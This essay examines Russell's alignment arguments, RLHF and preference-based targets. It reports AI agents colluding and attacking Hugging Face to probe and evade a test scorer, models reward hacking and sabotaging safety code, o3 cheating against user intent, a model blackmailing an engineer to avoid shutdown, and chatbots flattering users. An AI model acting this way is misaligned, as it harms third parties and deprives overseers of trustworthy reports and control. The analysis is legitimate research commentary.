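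A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit known software flaws. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had received impossible tasks by accident. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

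This closely resembles the textbook's chess machine, which looks beyond the chessboard for ways to win. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Understanding what people wanted didn't stop them, which is consistent with Russell's argument against Brooks and Mitchell.

But the agents did not behave like simple maximizers of the score OpenAI wrote. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and put great effort into getting around this check. OpenAI hadn't implemented the check, so METR thinks a simpler cheat would have worked. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A machine that cared only about its own score would not do that unless it thought it had already lost, and some of these agents did think so. But the agents also seemed generally inclined to help one another.

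METR's investigation did not cover how training produced this behavior. The agents may have learned to seek high scores, to finish tasks at any cost, or to cooperate with whoever asked. Each of these would explain part of what they did. The incident is good evidence that pressure to pass a test can lead capable systems to do serious harm, and weaker evidence that the agents had adopted the test score as their goal.

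### Goals that nobody wrote down

Russell's first premise was that people can't write down everything they care about. With language models, they don't have to write it all down again for each request. If someone asks a chatbot how to get their mother out of a burning building, it doesn't suggest a gas explosion, because it has learned from a vast amount of writing what people in that position want. A speaker in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a dialogue posted on LessWrong, recalls that after reading Omohundro in 2009, they found the problem hopeless and would have balked at the idea of building helpful general AI by copying human data.

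The older argument often pictured a powerful machine that took its instructions literally, which leaves a gap because language models can understand what people mean. The danger remains, because a model can understand what a user wants without acting on it. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its cheating matched what the user had intended, o3 answered no every time.

A different difficulty is that even a correct objective may not determine what a machine pursues. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent usually ran to the right-hand end anyway. The reward had been correct throughout, and the agent was skilled, but it had learned to reach a place instead of a coin.

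In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic taught a language model ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also misbehaved in other tests and sometimes sabotaged code intended for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the reward function.

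Yudkowsky and Soares center their book on this gap between training and goals. Russell had set it aside in *If We Succeed* (2022), writing that the dangerous objectives would be ones "we ourselves have inserted," with no need to suppose that machines generate their own. That is true of a route planner's objective and of a language model's training objective. Whether it is also true of the language model's goals depends on facts about training that nobody fully understands.

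Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that researchers usually describe this problem as a mismatch between the utility function a machine learned and the one people intended. This description keeps the standard model's language and assumes the machine has learned something close to a utility function. A model that cheats when it can see the scorer, behaves well under stricter instructions and takes risks for other agents may not have one consistent set of goals to compare with anyone's intentions.

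### What Russell has said since 2022

In the same 2022 essay, Russell thought it likely that over the coming decade AI would move away from "end-to-end deep learning," in which a single neural network learns a whole task from data. He expected engineers to return to systems with separate parts based on logic and probability, and to use deep learning mainly to connect them to raw data such as images. In his view, neural networks generalized badly, needed too much data, were hard to inspect and couldn't express general knowledge well. He thought a failure in a flagship project such as self-driving cars might also turn people against them. He called the language understanding of systems at the time "brittle and often parrot-like."

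ChatGPT came out that November. The decade Russell had in mind isn't over, but large neural networks trained on text have so far become more central to AI. He acknowledged that many colleagues disagreed with his forecast, and his argument against fixed objectives doesn't depend on it. The forecast does help explain why his alternative describes a machine with an explicit list of possible preferences and a probability for each. Engineers could build that into a system made of separate, readable parts much more easily than into a language model.

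By May 2023, a few months before *Human Compatible* was reissued with a new afterword, Russell no longer assumed that people would know a dangerous machine's objective. In CNN's *The amazing and frightening potential of AI* (2023), he said of large language models that "we don't know if they have their own internal goals that they've learned." He wanted to rebuild AI on a different foundation.

Russell's later forecasts are harder to reconcile. In an interview from early 2026, *‘75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed’*, Sinha reported Russell's estimate that the current effort had about a 75 percent chance of failing because of technical limitations. Russell did credit GPT-4 with solving problems that clearly weren't in its training data. Late that year, Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reported him saying artificial general intelligence was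 one to four years away.

Russell may have changed his mind, since he also cited recent results in mathematics, but a simpler explanation is that Mint mistook an estimate by the leaders of AI companies for his. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, which covers the same event, attributes a range of 2027 to 2030 to those leaders, or one to four years from 2026. Russell added that he was an outsider and did not know how far the companies had got.

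At that event he also gave a new account of the danger. He said researchers tried to build rational machines from the late 1950s until about 2020, but then "started just imitating human beings." The people whose words went into the training data want to be rich, stay alive and gain power, so he thinks machines that imitate them will probably have those objectives too.

A machine that imitates people might want what they want, such as coffee. This conflicts with Russell's proposed replacement for the standard model, in which the ideal robot helps people get coffee without wanting any itself. The conflict is different from the King Midas problem, in which someone gives the machine the wrong objective.

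Russell doesn't give enough support for the step from imitating people to sharing their objectives. A model trained on many people's writing can continue a miser's letters or a monk's, but it can't have the aims of both. Later training may determine which aims, if any, it keeps. Russell says that "we know for a fact" that AI systems have a very strong instinct for self-preservation, and cites tests in which a model blackmailed the engineer who was going to switch it off. But researchers deliberately designed such tests to leave the model few other options, so the results show that models can act this way without establishing that they have an instinct to do so.

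His two explanations also lead to different predictions. As LeCun pointed out, the coffee robot has no reason to resist being switched off once it has delivered the coffee. A machine that had copied the human wish to stay alive should resist even with nothing left to do. The models in the shutdown experiment still had math problems to solve, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

Russell still makes the older critique. In the interview with ERR Novaator, he says that reinforcement learning has trained chatbots to please their users, so they give the answers users expect even when those answers are false. This is an example of a wrong objective, and he recommends the same remedy as before, a machine that is never entirely certain of its goal. Asked about updating AIMA, he says that a fifth edition would begin by explaining that the models have grown.

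Russell has also begun to call for a safety requirement that doesn't depend on his own design. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Russell compared simply slowing down to driving toward a cliff at 40 miles per hour instead of 60, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He wanted companies to demonstrate that a system has the necessary safety properties before they release it, as aircraft makers have to. To meet this requirement with a language model, a company would need better evidence than anyone now has about what goals these models pursue.

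### Preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors object to what they call "preferentism", a part of the standard model that Russell kept. It is the view that preferences adequately represent what people value, that being rational means satisfying them as far as possible, and that AI should therefore satisfy them too. One co-author, Micah Carroll, had worked with Russell on how recommendation systems change their users.

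Some researchers argue that RLHF doesn't really teach a model what people prefer. Companies ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless. A rater who enjoys rude jokes may still mark the polite answer as better, because she is judging how well each answer meets a standard. Her choices are evidence about the standard and may reveal little about what she wants for herself.

Scores like these can work well for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such scores can guide an assistant that helps someone in all areas of life for many years, because values conflict and preferences change.

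Combining many people's judgments creates a further problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that RLHF in effect combines raters' choices by a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, A averages 1.2 points and B averages 1.4. The reward model therefore scores B higher, although most raters prefer A. That may be a reasonable compromise, but nobody chose it, and a single score doesn't show that the raters disagreed.

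Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend aligning AI with standards appropriate to its role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and it leaves hard choices to them. It also respects other people and may refuse to help its user harm them. The uncertainty about what someone wants comes from assistance games, so they keep Russell's idea that AI should be uncertain but reject the idea that preferences are what it should be uncertain about.

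Most responses in 2026 extended this criticism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adopts the term "preferentist" and objects that current methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that RLHF treats a deep moral commitment the same as a passing taste. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people partly form their preferences while using AI, so measuring their satisfaction can't distinguish a system that respects them from one that has changed what they want. *Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, rejects aggregated preferences as a target even when they are coherent, because they often lead societies into dysfunction.

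A role-based standard can itself become a fixed objective, with the usual gaps, if a company writes down what a good assistant does, trains a reward model on that description and stops updating it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in these standards to negotiate them. That might keep the standards up to date, but it doesn't settle how a model should act between revisions.

Part of the criticism also doesn't apply to Russell, because he doesn't equate a preference with a rater's choice between two answers. In *Human Compatible*, he imagines showing someone two films, each depicting in full detail a life they might lead. He supposes that an adult could say which they prefer, or that they are indifferent. He accepts that people can be inconsistent. Someone might prefer plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage, so that whichever pizza they got, they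 would prefer another. But if they would rather have any of the three than go hungry, a robot can still usefully serve one.

He writes that to avoid catastrophe, it is enough that adults can recognize a catastrophic future when someone describes it to them in great detail. This assumption is much weaker than the one Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attack, and it survives most of their objections. But it doesn't settle whether a person should watch the films before or after using AI has changed what they want. And no one can show such films to the people who rate chatbot answers, who usually choose between two short pieces of text.
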